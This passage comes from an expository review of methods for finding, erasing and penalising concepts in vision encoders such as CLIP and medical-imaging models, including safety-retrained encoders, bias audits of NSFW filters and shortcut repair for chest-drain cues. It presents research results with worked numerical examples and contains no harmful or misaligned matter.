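Such links are common in the captioned web images that encoders learn from. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labeled the people in a public collection of 400 million images and found that it disproportionately links men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, with crime-related and negative content. A linear fit based on co-occurrence rates in the data predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. Goh and colleagues studied a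 CLIP model with different training data, so these findings explain their neuron only indirectly.

Because neurons often lack a single clear meaning, later methods look for directions instead.

### Reading concepts from CLIP's weights

SITH, which Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, released in March 2026, finds directions in CLIP's weights without running any images through the model. It examines attention heads, which move information between patches. The weights that determine what information a head passes on form a matrix W. SITH splits W into a sum of simple parts, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

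W = Σ σ(i) u(i) v(i)ᵀ.

Here u(i) is a direction the head responds to in its input, v(i) is the direction it then adds to its output, and σ(i) is the strength of the link between them. Suppose one part of a head represents the colour green and has strength 3, and another represents weapons and has strength 2. If a patch matches the first input direction by 1 and the second by 0.5, the head adds 3 × 1 = 3 units of "green" and 2 × 0.5 = 1 unit of "weapon". Setting the second strength to zero removes the head's "weapon" output and leaves its "green" output unchanged.

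SITH next describes each output direction in words. It projects the direction into the space that CLIP's images and texts share, then picks phrases from ConceptNet, a public list of about 1.35 million concepts. Taking only the closest phrase could mislead, since a direction for red apples might come out as just "apple" or just "red". SITH therefore adds phrases one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest

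score = match with the part not yet explained + λ × average similarity to the phrases already chosen.

The second term keeps the description coherent. With λ = 0.3 and five phrases per direction, one description combined ocean beaches, surf culture and places in southern California.

The choice of phrase list matters a great deal for harmful content. Two lists from earlier research, with 3,498 and about 15,000 entries, leave out unsafe terms that ConceptNet includes.

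The last four layers of the CLIP model that Gentile and colleagues studied contain 4,096 directions, too many to read by hand, so they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, rate each direction's description from 1 to 5 for its relation to hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They set the strength to zero for directions rated 4 or 5 and to −1 for those rated 3. A strength of −1 reverses a direction's output, so the "weapon" part in the example would add −0.5 units. This is surprising because the directions with the weaker link to harm are changed more.

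### Backgrounds respond to the edit, harmful content barely does

Gentile and colleagues first tried a similar procedure on Waterbirds. They asked the language model to find directions related to backgrounds or locations, then set every direction rated 3 or more to zero. TextSpan, the earlier method in the table, describes whole attention heads, so it can't remove a background without also switching off everything else the head does.

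| Version of CLIP | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Heads chosen with TextSpan removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Directions chosen with SITH removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

This is a large gain for a method that needs no training and no labeled images, and the comparison with random directions shows that the choice of directions mattered. The researchers told the language model to look for backgrounds, so the audit wasn't blind.

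They tested the removal of harmful content on ViSU, a dataset that pairs ordinary images and captions with artificially generated harmful versions. CLIP searched a pool containing both. The table shows how often the correct safe item was among the top ten results. The table also includes Safe-CLIP, a 2024 version of CLIP retrained to avoid harmful content.

| Query | Unmodified CLIP | CLIP edited with SITH | Safe-CLIP |
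|---|---|---|---|
| Safe caption | 75.1% | 74.5% | 69.2% |
| Safe image | 77.0% | 77.3% | 73.9% |
| Harmful caption | 29.3% | 29.5% | 46.3% |
| Harmful image | 38.9% | 40.4% | 62.3% |

For harmful queries, SITH improved the results by only 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points. Safe-CLIP did far better, but it started from a different CLIP model, so its retraining may not account for the whole difference. Gentile and colleagues point out that their version beats Safe-CLIP on safe queries, but unmodified CLIP also beats Safe-CLIP on those queries.

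The effect is probably small partly because SITH changes only the attention heads in the last four layers of the image encoder. Harmful content could still reach the embedding through earlier layers or through the other components of each layer, and the text encoder, which processes the harmful captions, is unchanged. Some descriptions may also be wrong. The experiment shows that CLIP has directions whose closest descriptions are harmful, but not that these directions carry most of what CLIP represents about harm.

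### Auditing without illegal images

In many countries, possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime even for researchers, so an auditor can't collect a few hundred examples and train a probe, as they could for chest drains. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) notes that LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion web images, was taken offline after an investigation found thousands of suspected cases of such material in it.

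Researchers have had to find substitutes for child sexual abuse material in their tests. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) used an ethical proxy to study whether removing all pictures of children from training data would stop people from using image generators to make such material. It also found that current detectors can't remove every picture of a child from a dataset.

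With SITH, an auditor can instead search for an illegal concept using the model's weights, a list of words, and the average embedding of a large set of ordinary web pictures, none of which has to show anything harmful. Gentile and colleagues use this average to correct for CLIP's image and text embeddings sitting in slightly different regions of the shared space.

Checking the result is harder. For ordinary concepts, Gentile and colleagues confirmed each direction's description by looking at the pictures that best matched it, which nobody could lawfully do here. They also needed ViSU's generated harmful images to measure how well the suppression had worked. An auditor could zero every direction with a suspicious description and still be unable to measure what remained, which the ViSU results suggest could be a lot.

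### From Safe-CLIP to ShieldCLIP

Retraining the encoder is more effective but can damage its ordinary abilities. Safe-CLIP retrained CLIP on sets containing a safe image, its caption, and a generated harmful version of each. Training moved the embedding of each harmful item towards that of its safe counterpart, while other loss terms kept the embeddings of safe items close to their original positions.

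In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP and Safe-CLIP on 11 sets of ordinary photographs, which the models classified by matching them with class names. Average accuracy fell from 74.3% for the original CLIP to 52.2% for Safe-CLIP. They attribute the drop to two features of Safe-CLIP's training. Many harmful items were paired with safe ones that matched them poorly. For example, a caption about a gun on a table next to a child was paired with one about a cake. Training also pushed each harmful item away from all the other safe captions in the batch, including some that would have been better matches.

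SafeR-CLIP, their own version from November 2025, uses the original CLIP to find the safe caption closest in meaning to each harmful one. For a harmful image, part of the training then compares just two captions:

loss = log(1 + exp(similarity to harmful caption − similarity to safe caption)).

In an invented example, if the similarities are 0.30 and 0.10, the loss is 0.80. If training reverses the similarities, the loss falls to 0.60. The formula includes no other captions, so this term doesn't push suitable alternatives away.

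SafeR-CLIP's average accuracy was 60.2%, which recovers 8.0 of the 22.1 points that Safe-CLIP lost. When Yousaf and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the safe pairs alone, it scored 67.3%, so about half of SafeR-CLIP's remaining 14.1-point loss may come from further training on a narrow dataset rather than from moving harmful concepts.

*ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, September 2026) identified another fault in the training data. Safe-CLIP treated every generated item as harmful, but a harmful caption doesn't always produce a harmful picture. A caption about fraud might produce an ordinary office scene. In ShieldCLIP's new dataset of 195,000 sets, automatic classifiers judged both the generated caption and image harmful in 52.3% of cases, only one of them in 38.9%, and neither in 8.8%. ShieldCLIP's training uses separate labels for captions and images and moves only the harmful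 ones. In a check of 1,000 pairs, people agreed with 86% of the caption labels and 81% of the image labels.

The next table combines the two papers' results. The accuracy figures for six datasets are averages calculated from Poppi and colleagues' results. The last two columns show how often the top search result for a harmful query on the new dataset was also harmful.

| Encoder | Accuracy, 11 datasets | Accuracy, 6 datasets | Harmful result, caption query | Harmful result, image query |
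|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3% | 80.2% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% | 73.4% | 62.9% | 71.2% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2% | 77.1% | 21.0% | 23.1% |
| ShieldCLIP | Not reported | 78.6% | 3.5% | 20.8% |

ShieldCLIP seems to have lost only 1.7 points of ordinary accuracy on the six datasets, but its loss would probably be larger on the harder set of 11, where Safe-CLIP lost 22.1 points compared with 6.8 on the six. ShieldCLIP matched the original CLIP on one set of everyday objects and beat it on a set of small images, but its accuracy on photographs of food fell from 88.1% to 79.5%.

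The retrieval results vary widely depending on who ran the test. When real harmful photographs from the NudeNet collection were used as queries, Yousaf and colleagues report that SafeR-CLIP returned harmful captions 10.7% of the time, while Poppi and colleagues measured 70.3%. The two tests differed in their details, but the gap is so wide that a buyer should not rely on either figure alone.

Testing retrieval in only one direction can be just as misleading. Poppi and colleagues trained a variant using only the loss terms that pull matching embeddings together, without those that keep different items apart. It never retrieved a harmful image for a harmful caption but always retrieved a harmful caption for a harmful image, so testing only the first direction would have given it a perfect score.

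ShieldCLIP's retrained text encoder also reduced the share of harmful images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from a public set of risky prompts, from 38.1% to 3.5%. Those figures come from the classifiers that had labelled the training images, but the share fell similarly under a different safety classifier, from 24.8% to 1.8%. Image quality got somewhat worse, with a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images rising from 14.7 to 17.8.

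### Harmless photographs of women

Leu and colleagues tested whether three filters for "not safe for work" (NSFW) images treat harmless pictures fairly. Researchers have used these filters to clean datasets or screen generated pictures. One, NSFW-CNN, is an ordinary image classifier. The other two use the same kind of frozen CLIP encoder but process its output differently. CLIP-classifier adds a small network trained on about 242,000 images, and CLIP-distance compares each image with 17 undisclosed concepts.

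All the test images were harmless, so every flag was a false alarm. The table gives the false-alarm rates on captioned web images and on everyday scenes from COCO.

| Filter | Women, web | Men, web | Women, COCO | Men, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things, such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. CLIP-classifier wrongly flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people.

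The two CLIP filters show how much the readout matters. Both start from CLIP embeddings, but on the web pictures the gap between women and men was 17.9 points for CLIP-classifier and 1.4 points for CLIP-distance. An auditor who examined only the encoder could not have predicted this difference. The larger gap most likely comes from the data used to train CLIP-classifier's readout, but the researchers had few details about how its developers chose those images.

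Cleaning a training dataset with a filter like this can also worsen its gender imbalance. The web sample had 7,069 pictures of men and 4,037 of women, a ratio of 1.75 to 1. At the rates in the table, CLIP-classifier would remove about 750 of the women's pictures and 50 of the men's, raising the ratio to about 2.1 to 1.

The rate of flagging also varied with age and skin tone. CLIP-classifier flagged 12.3% of pictures of people aged 15 to 29, compared with 3.5% for those aged 30 to 64. The other two filters flagged children most often, reaching 9.1% with CLIP-distance, and the researchers suspect that bare skin in ordinary baby photographs is part of the reason. All three filters flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin, but this result is less certain because the web sample had about eight times as many pictures of people with lighter skin.

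Leu and colleagues used heatmaps to look for causes. The heatmaps for CLIP-classifier centred on faces, especially women's. In one picture, the heatmap highlighted a woman's face although the man beside her was showing much more skin. The heatmaps for CLIP-distance sometimes highlighted food, such as sausages and doughnuts, which suggests that the filter confuses certain shapes with sexual content.

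These shortcuts are plausible, but the heatmaps don't prove that the filters use them. The pictures of women and men differed in clothing, pose and framing as well as gender, and the researchers did not vary these one at a time. They also did not measure how much harmful content each filter missed, partly because they lacked reliable test data and partly because downloading and storing such material raises ethical concerns. A filter with few false alarms could therefore be letting more harmful content through.

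### Raciness scores and a single garment

Two reporters tested commercial filters more directly for The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023). They submitted hundreds of photographs to services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, some of which rate how "racy", or sexually suggestive, a picture is. Microsoft's service gave a photograph of two women in underwear a score of 96% and one of two men in underwear 14%. It also rated a photograph of a pregnant woman's belly as sexually suggestive with 90% confidence. All three companies' services gave high scores or explicit labels to a US National Cancer Institute picture showing how to do a breast examination.

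One of the reporters, Gianluca Mauro, then posed for test photos himself. Microsoft's raciness score was below 22% when he was bare-chested in long trousers. It rose to 97% when he put on a bra, and to 99% when someone held the bra next to him. Because the person was the same each time, this is much better evidence of what the score relies on than a comparison of different women and men. A filter that treats women's underwear as a sign of sexual content will flag more pictures of women, even if it doesn't respond to gender.

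The reporters also posted pictures on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. The photograph of the women in underwear got eight views in an hour, and the one of the men got 655. This fits their suspicion that the platform was hiding racy posts, but many other things can affect how many views a single post gets. Microsoft said that its initial results did not suggest a disproportionately higher rate of false alarms for women. The reporters did not publish error rates for a representative sample, so we can't tell from their findings who is right. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, suggested to them that the people who labeled the training images may have judged women and men by different standards, in which case even a filter that learned the labels perfectly would reproduce the bias.

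### Missed images and hateful memes

More recent tests focus on the harmful content that filters miss. *UnsafeBench* (2024) compares eight image-safety classifiers on about 10,000 labeled real and generated images in 11 categories. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (2026) tests whether classifiers still recognise sexual content when its surroundings change. On 36,000 generated images, the classifiers tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini, misclassified between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual images. A filter that depends on typical surroundings would make such mistakes, but error rates alone can't show which cue is responsible.

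Hateful memes are harder still, because the harm often comes from the combination of a picture and a caption. *ExPO-HM* (2025) trains a model to write an explanation before it classifies a meme. In one case from the paper's error analysis, the explanations focused on the absence of slurs or named groups and did not mention that the meme dehumanised the people in the picture. The model may be using explicit words as a shortcut for detecting hate. But a written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and the analysis covers only a few memes. A better test would be to check whether the classification changes when a slur is removed from a hateful meme or quoted in a harmless one.

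Fairness audits of commercial moderation services have mostly used text. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) tests four such services for differences by gender, ethnicity, disability, sexual orientation and ideology, and leaves images to future work.

The table shows which of the studies used concept discovery.

| Study | What it tested | Concept discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Concepts in CLIP | Yes, by examining neurons |
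| Gentile and colleagues | Concepts in CLIP | Yes, from the weights |
| Leu and colleagues | False alarms in three filters | No, heatmaps |
| The Guardian | Commercial raciness scores | No, paired photographs |
| *UnsafeBench* | Errors of image-safety classifiers | No, labelled images |
| *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* | Missed content in new surroundings | No, generated images |
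| *ExPO-HM* | Errors on hateful memes | No, written explanations |

Concept discovery has therefore helped to describe the encoder but has not yet explained the false alarms, although the tools to do so exist. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) verifies more than 120 concepts in CLIP and uses the latents to study gender bias in classifiers of celebrity faces, partly by changing concepts and observing the effect. CLIP-classifier also takes CLIP embeddings as input, so an auditor could use the same analysis to test whether latents for faces, make-up or underwear raise its score.

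### Erasing a concept and detecting it

Safety training can make an encoder worse at moderation. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* documentation describes a filter for cleaning image datasets that takes embeddings from CLIP's ViT-L/14 model and returns a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (NSFW). According to NVIDIA's *image.classifiers.nsfw* page, the filter comes from LAION, so it is apparently the same CLIP-classifier that Leu and colleagues audited. The filter can work only if harmful and harmless pictures have different embeddings.

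ShieldCLIP's training aims to remove that difference. Let x be a harmful picture and c(x) the same picture with the harmful content taken out. Poppi and colleagues want their encoder E to satisfy

E(x) ≈ E(c(x)).

If the two embeddings were equal, any readout g would give g(E(x)) = g(E(c(x))), so no filter built on them, however well trained, could tell the harmful picture from the clean one.

Poppi and colleagues connected ShieldCLIP to LLaVA, a language model that describes images, and gave it 1,000 harmful photographs from each of three collections. The share of descriptions that mentioned harmful content fell from 58.6% to 12.5% on the first, from 32.4% to 6.2% on the second and from 8.8% to 2.5% on the third. This is the intended improvement for a chatbot, but a moderator who relies on the descriptions to find harmful pictures would miss most of what the original system would have caught.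 In one published example, the original system described a sink of what looked like blood and a possible injury. With ShieldCLIP, it described a sink filled with water, which would not alert a team looking for signs of self-harm.

The loss could easily go unnoticed. One version of ShieldCLIP has the same ViT-L/14 design that NVIDIA's filter is built to use, and Poppi and colleagues deliberately kept its embeddings of safe content close to the original ones. If a developer swapped in ShieldCLIP, the filter would still run, and it would probably score harmless images normally but give harmful ones lower scores than before. A test set of harmless images, like the one Leu and colleagues used, would not reveal the problem and might even show fewer false alarms.

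The erasure is incomplete, since ShieldCLIP still returned harmful captions for about a fifth of harmful image queries. A new filter trained on its embeddings might recover some of the lost ability to detect harmful content, just as probes could still identify sex and race in chest X-ray embeddings after Kim and colleagues subtracted the linear signal. But a moderator has little reason to use a weakened encoder when the original is available. Even the developers of the safer encoders relied on the original. Yousaf and colleagues used it to match harmful captions with safe ones, and Poppi and colleagues used it to choose which harmful concepts to add to each caption.

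A company can avoid the conflict by keeping the original encoder for moderation and using the altered one only for search and image generation, but it would then have to run two encoders and restrict access to the original. It could also leave the encoder unchanged and use the harmful directions to flag harmful inputs. *AEIOU* (2024) does this for prompts to image generators. For each attention head in CLIP's text encoder, it finds a direction along which unsafe prompts score high and ordinary prompts score low, then flags new prompts that align with it. The paper argues that these internal directions are better suited to moderation than the final embedding, where unsafe content can be mixed with other meanings.

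Sparse autoencoders can both detect unwanted concepts and suppress them. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) uses latents to identify an unwanted concept, then switches those latents off so that an image generator can't produce it. Because this happens while the generator is running, a moderation system could read the same latents without switching them off.

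## Removing a concept or stopping its use

An auditor who finds that a pneumothorax model relies on chest drains can change either the embedding or the readout. If the auditor erases the concept from the embedding, a readout can no longer detect the drain. Changing the readout instead leaves the drain detectable but stops the diagnosis from depending on it.

Whether to repair the readout or erase the concept depends on who else uses the encoder. If another product, such as a device counter, has to detect drains, the developer should repair the readout. But this protects only that readout, and another diagnostic model later trained on the same encoder could learn the same shortcut. Erasure protects every readout built on the altered embeddings, but it may remove useful information along with the drain concept.

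### Projection and LEACE

The simplest way to erase a concept is projection. The developer estimates the direction v, scaled to length 1, and replaces each embedding z with

z′ = z − (v · z)v,

which sets the embedding's position along v to zero.

In the earlier example of plasters on skin, dark and bright photographs had embeddings of (0, 0) and (2, 2) without a plaster, and (1, 0) and (3, 2) with one. Projecting out the plaster's direction, (1, 0), deletes the first number, which removes the plaster but also the information about brightness in that number.

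Projecting out the best detector's direction, (1, −1), would not remove all information about the plaster. It leaves only the sum of the two numbers, which is 0 or 4 without a plaster and 1 or 5 with one. The sum is still higher on average with a plaster, so another linear readout could partly detect it.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that uses both directions. It measures the concept with the best linear detector, then subtracts the measured amount along the direction in which the concept moves the embedding. In the example, the detector's value is 1 with a plaster and 0 without, and its average is 0.5. LEACE takes the detector's value minus this average and subtracts the result from the first number, which lowers that number by 0.5 with a plaster and raises it by 0.5 without. Both dark photographs become (0.5, 0) and both bright ones become (2.5, 2), so the numbers no longer show which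 photographs have a plaster, but both still reflect brightness.

The general formula is

z′ = z − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (z − μ),

where μ is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. P then picks out the one direction that correlates with the concept, and Σ^(1/2) reverses the rescaling. Afterwards, images with and without the concept have the same average embedding, so the best linear probe can do no better than give every image the same score. Among all linear maps (with a constant added) that achieve this, LEACE changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared change.

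Linear erasure can still leave a cue readable by a nonlinear probe, as happened with sex and race in chest X-rays.

### Erasing a cue linked to the disease

Erasure causes a further problem when the cue and the diagnosis tend to occur together. He, Li and colleagues (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026) studied this with CANDID-PTX, a dataset of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The counts below follow from the dataset's published totals.

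| X-rays | Chest drain | No chest drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 |

About 88% of the X-rays with a drain show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. A readout that ignored drains and gave every pneumothorax a score of 1 and every other X-ray a score of 0 would therefore average 0.88 on X-rays with a drain and 0.11 on those without. LEACE makes this readout impossible because it forces the two averages to be equal for every linear score. If a pneumothorax still adds 1 to the score, the readout has to subtract 0.77 whenever there is a drain. This reverses the original shortcut by counting the drain as evidence against pneumothorax, so a patient with both scores only 0.23 more than a healthy patient without a drain.

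He and colleagues derive the resulting loss for scores that follow a bell curve with equal spread in all four groups. If the readout's AUC is 0.90 among patients with the same drain status, their formula gives an AUC of 0.62 for distinguishing treated pneumothorax patients from healthy patients without a drain. Weighting every kind of pair by the counts in the table gives an overall AUC of about 0.79. In this idealised case, erasure doesn't affect comparisons among patients without drains, who most need the diagnosis.

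The researchers also prove that this kind of erasure cannot be complete. If a cue and a diagnosis correlate, and the erased embeddings still contain a linear signal for the diagnosis, they must also contain a linear signal for the cue among patients with the same diagnosis. In the experiments on CANDID-PTX, drains were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though the erased embeddings alone predicted drain status worse than the diagnosis alone did. That comparison could be mistaken for evidence that the erasure had worked.

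Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the average difference between images with and without a drain within each diagnosis, but leaves the link between drains and disease intact. It recovered most of the diagnostic performance that a linear readout lost under LEACE, while keeping drains about as hard to detect within a diagnosis. The researchers wanted to protect patients' privacy when hospitals share embeddings, but a developer repairing a shortcut faces the same conflict. TC-LEACE needs labels for both drains and disease, and enough patients with each combination of the two.

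### Ablating latents and balancing the groups

A developer with a sparse autoencoder can remove a concept by ablating its latents, as in the earlier experiments on driving planners and on harmful content in CLIP. If latent i has activation f(i) and dictionary entry d(i), ablation changes the embedding to

z′ = z − f(i) d(i).

Subtracting a latent's contribution from the original embedding avoids adding the SAE's reconstruction errors. But ablation works poorly if the SAE represents the chest drain with several latents, or uses one latent for both the drain and the collapsed lung.

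A developer can also leave the embeddings unchanged and retrain the readout on equal numbers of images from each combination of cue and label. The drain then no longer predicts the diagnosis, so using it doesn't improve the readout's predictions on the balanced set. In CANDID-PTX, the smallest group has 170 X-rays, so a balanced set would contain 4 × 170 = 680 images and leave out more than 96% of the collection. The developer could instead keep every image and give the rare ones more weight, but each X-ray with a drain and no pneumothorax would count as much as 93 X-rays with neither.

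*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that retraining the last layer and similar methods need group labels for training or validation. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) says that rebalancing often requires knowing exactly how the data will change, which is unrealistic when there are many spurious cues. Rebalancing is also impossible if every pneumothorax patient in the training data has a drain and nobody else does, because two of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain then have no examples.

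### Penalising the use of a concept

A penalty on reliance can work even then. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a November 2026 paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, train a model to minimise

loss = task loss + λ × average of ν(z, v)².

Here v is the concept direction, ν is an attribution that measures how much the class score s depends on the concept, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers tested seven versions of ν, including these four.

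| Penalty | Attribution ν |
|---|---|
| Gradient | ∇s(z) · v |
| Gradient × Input | (∇s(z) · v) × (z · v) |
| Deletion | Change in the score when the position along v becomes zero |
| Shuffle | Change in the score when the position along v comes from another image |

The first penalty uses the same derivative as TCAV, but to train the model instead of testing it. For a linear readout with weights w, all seven penalties are zero exactly when w · v = 0, provided the images vary along v.

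Suppose one readout recognises birds by the background, with a task loss of 0.02, and another by the bird itself, with a task loss of 0.05. Ordinary training favours the first. If the first readout's gradient along the background direction is 0.6 and λ is 1, the penalty raises its total loss to 0.02 + 0.6² = 0.38. The second readout has no gradient in that direction, so its loss stays at 0.05 and training now favours it.

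### Waterbirds without counterexamples

To test the penalties, Fel and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds in which all 2,066 training birds appeared on their usual background, so a model could fit the training labels using either the bird or the background. The test set showed each of 256 other birds on both backgrounds, making 128 images for each combination of bird type and background.

The team estimated the background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both land and water, by subtracting the average embedding on land from the average on water. This method requires no labels for the kind of bird. The pairs provided the information missing from the training set.

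They first trained a readout on a frozen DINOv2 encoder. All seven penalties raised worst-group accuracy above 94%, close to the result of training on balanced data. Projection and LEACE did about as well. After erasure, the original background direction detected the background at close to chance. The penalties left the background fully readable, as expected, because a penalty on the readout can't change the embeddings of a frozen encoder.

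When the team also trained the encoder, worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the penalties. The standard error is about 2 percentage points with 128 images per group, so the gain is far larger than chance could explain, but the ranking of the penalties is uncertain.

A trainable encoder can also satisfy some penalties by erasing the concept. Gradient × Input is a product, so it falls to zero if either the readout ignores the background or the encoder stops representing it. In the experiment, this penalty merged the embeddings of the same kind of bird on land and on water. The Gradient penalty improved accuracy while leaving the background readable, so it is the safer choice if another readout needs that information.

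The background direction can also change as the encoder trains, so the team recalculated it from the same pairs, usually every 100 training steps. In one test with updates every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95% after the first update and stayed there. With updates every 5,000 steps, the model's dependence on the background grew back between updates.

The choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty when the encoder was frozen. At the same penalty strength, worst-group accuracy was about 90% when the direction was the difference of averages and about 80% when it came from a probe, which fits the plaster example.

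The researchers also made the penalty depend on each picture's content. Using SAE latents from DINOv3, they trained a readout for golf balls to rely on the tee when one was visible and on the ball otherwise. In pictures with a tee, covering it lowered the class score by about 27%, compared with 7% for covering the ball. In pictures without a tee, the readout relied on the ball. They also trained two readouts for chainsaws, one to rely on the saw and the other on the wood. The penalty can therefore steer a model toward a bad cue as easily as a good one, so someone still has to decide which evidence is legitimate.

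### Chest drains flagged by a language model

Fel and colleagues then asked whether a language model could find the shortcut to penalise. They used 1,152 chest X-rays from CheXpert, half showing both a pneumothorax and a drain and half showing neither. The encoder was a frozen RAD-DINO with a linear readout.

The team trained an SAE with 12,288 latents on the encoder's patch embeddings and kept the 120 latents that best separated X-rays with and without a pneumothorax. They showed Claude Opus 5.5 the five X-rays that most activated each latent, with the active areas highlighted, and had it score the latent from 0 to 10. In one prompt, they told Claude that every pneumothorax case had a drain and asked for latents that marked tubes. In the other, they did not mention drains and asked for cues that were not evidence of pneumothorax, but they gave medical devices, image borders and printed text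 as examples. Claude flagged 24 latents with the first prompt and 38 with the second, with 18 in common. The second set included latents for electrode leads and for text at the edge of the image.

The researchers used these latents to score 600 additional X-rays. Within each diagnosis, they paired high-scoring images with low-scoring ones and calculated the average difference between their embeddings. Because drains vary in position and angle, they then added as many as seven more directions in which the pairs differed. The resulting eight-dimensional spaces contained almost all of the drain direction calculated from human labels.

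Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced groups. Several penalties matched or exceeded 56.0% when they used the directions found by the language model.

The test set had only 25 patients in each combination of drain and diagnosis, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. For an accuracy of 56%, the standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 25), or about 10 points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 37% to 73%. For 33.3%, the interval is about 18% to 53%. These intervals overlap, although comparing the models on the same patients could be more precise. The researchers averaged three training runs, but this doesn't add patients to the test set. Small advantages over balanced training could easily be due to chance, particularly because the team compared many combinations of penalty and direction.

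Even the balanced result is poor, because guessing would be right half the time. The experiment suggests that the repair can undo much of the damage from the shortcut, but the repaired model would have little clinical use.

The search for the shortcut also relied partly on drain labels. Neither prompt gave the language model these labels for individual images, but the researchers used them to draw the 600 additional X-rays equally from each group and to select the penalty settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. A hospital without drain labels could not carry out either step.

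### Finding, correcting and retesting a medical model

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair cycle called Reveal2Revise, in which developers find a suspicious cue, represent it inside the model, correct the model and test it again. The paper applies the cycle to images of the skin and digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms.

Auditors first look for unusual groups of images with methods such as SpRAy. In a melanoma classifier, images with rulers were scattered across the heatmap clusters but formed a clear group in the relevance scores from a deeper layer. People still have to decide whether an unusual group reflects an error or a rare medical sign.

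Next, people fit a concept vector to the few examples found so far and use it to rank the remaining images. They inspect the highest-ranked images, correct the labels and fit the vector again. This revealed rulers and pacemakers that the original labels had missed. The accuracy of the ranking depended on the layer. In one network, a vector from an early layer ranked X-rays with pacemakers above those without at an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.98 for a later layer.

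To test the corrections, the researchers inserted a black circle resembling the edge of a microscope lens into 20% of the melanoma training images. They measured accuracy on clean test images and on test images with the circle added to every class. The mask penalty in the table discourages reliance on the pixels the circle covers. The concept penalty, like the Gradient penalty above, discourages sensitivity along the concept direction.

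| Correction | VGG16, clean / with circle | ResNet50, clean / with circle | Vision transformer, clean / with circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 25% | 87% / 28% | 81% / 27% |
| Mask penalty | 82% / 73% | 84% / 51% | 77% / 59% |
| Concept penalty | 82% / 64% | 86% / 76% | 81% / 31% |
| Projection | 42% / 58% | 82% / 59% | 81% / 30% |
| Projection only when the circle is detected | 84% / 59% | 87% / 60% | 81% / 30% |

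No single correction was best for all three networks. Projection halved VGG16's accuracy on clean images. Pahde and colleagues attribute this drop to the loss of medical features that shared the circle's direction. Applying projection only when the model detected the circle avoided nearly all of the drop.

In the vision transformer, the concept penalty reduced the measured sensitivity to the circle from 1.47 to 0, but accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%. The model had stopped using the one direction the penalty covered, but the circle still affected its decisions. Retesting therefore has to include changed images, because developers who checked only the sensitivity score would have concluded that the repair had worked perfectly.

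These accuracy tests used cues that the researchers could insert into any image. Real rulers and pacemakers are harder to test this way, so there is less evidence that the corrections work on them.

### Repairing regions and explanations

*RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) both finds spurious concepts and repairs the model, for image-text models fine-tuned on a specialised dataset. It cuts images into regions and clusters the regions' embeddings. It looks for clusters that resemble the wrong class name in misclassified images, then ranks them by how much accuracy changes when they are present. During a second round of fine-tuning, it pulls the other regions towards the correct class name and pushes the flagged ones away.

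The researchers tested how well the method finds spurious cues on 654 models whose cues were known. On average, 61.8% of the ten regions it ranked highest contained the planted cue, compared with 21.2% for a random ranking. None of the four earlier methods beat the random ranking. All the methods were given correct outlines of the regions, which an auditor would not usually have.

RaVL's repair step raised worst-group accuracy from 31.0% to 40.8%, while a simpler method, upsampling training data, reached 37.7%. These figures cover only the 106 cases on real photographs where more than 80% of RaVL's top regions contained the cue. Using the discovery step, Varma and colleagues also found that PubMedCLIP recognised an enlarged heart 15.3 percentage points more often when metal clothing clips were visible, but they did not report repairing that model.

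Developers can also train a model with masks that show which part of each image it should use. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, November 2026) compared several ways to do this. The researchers placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background typical of the class, or a colour cast over the whole image.

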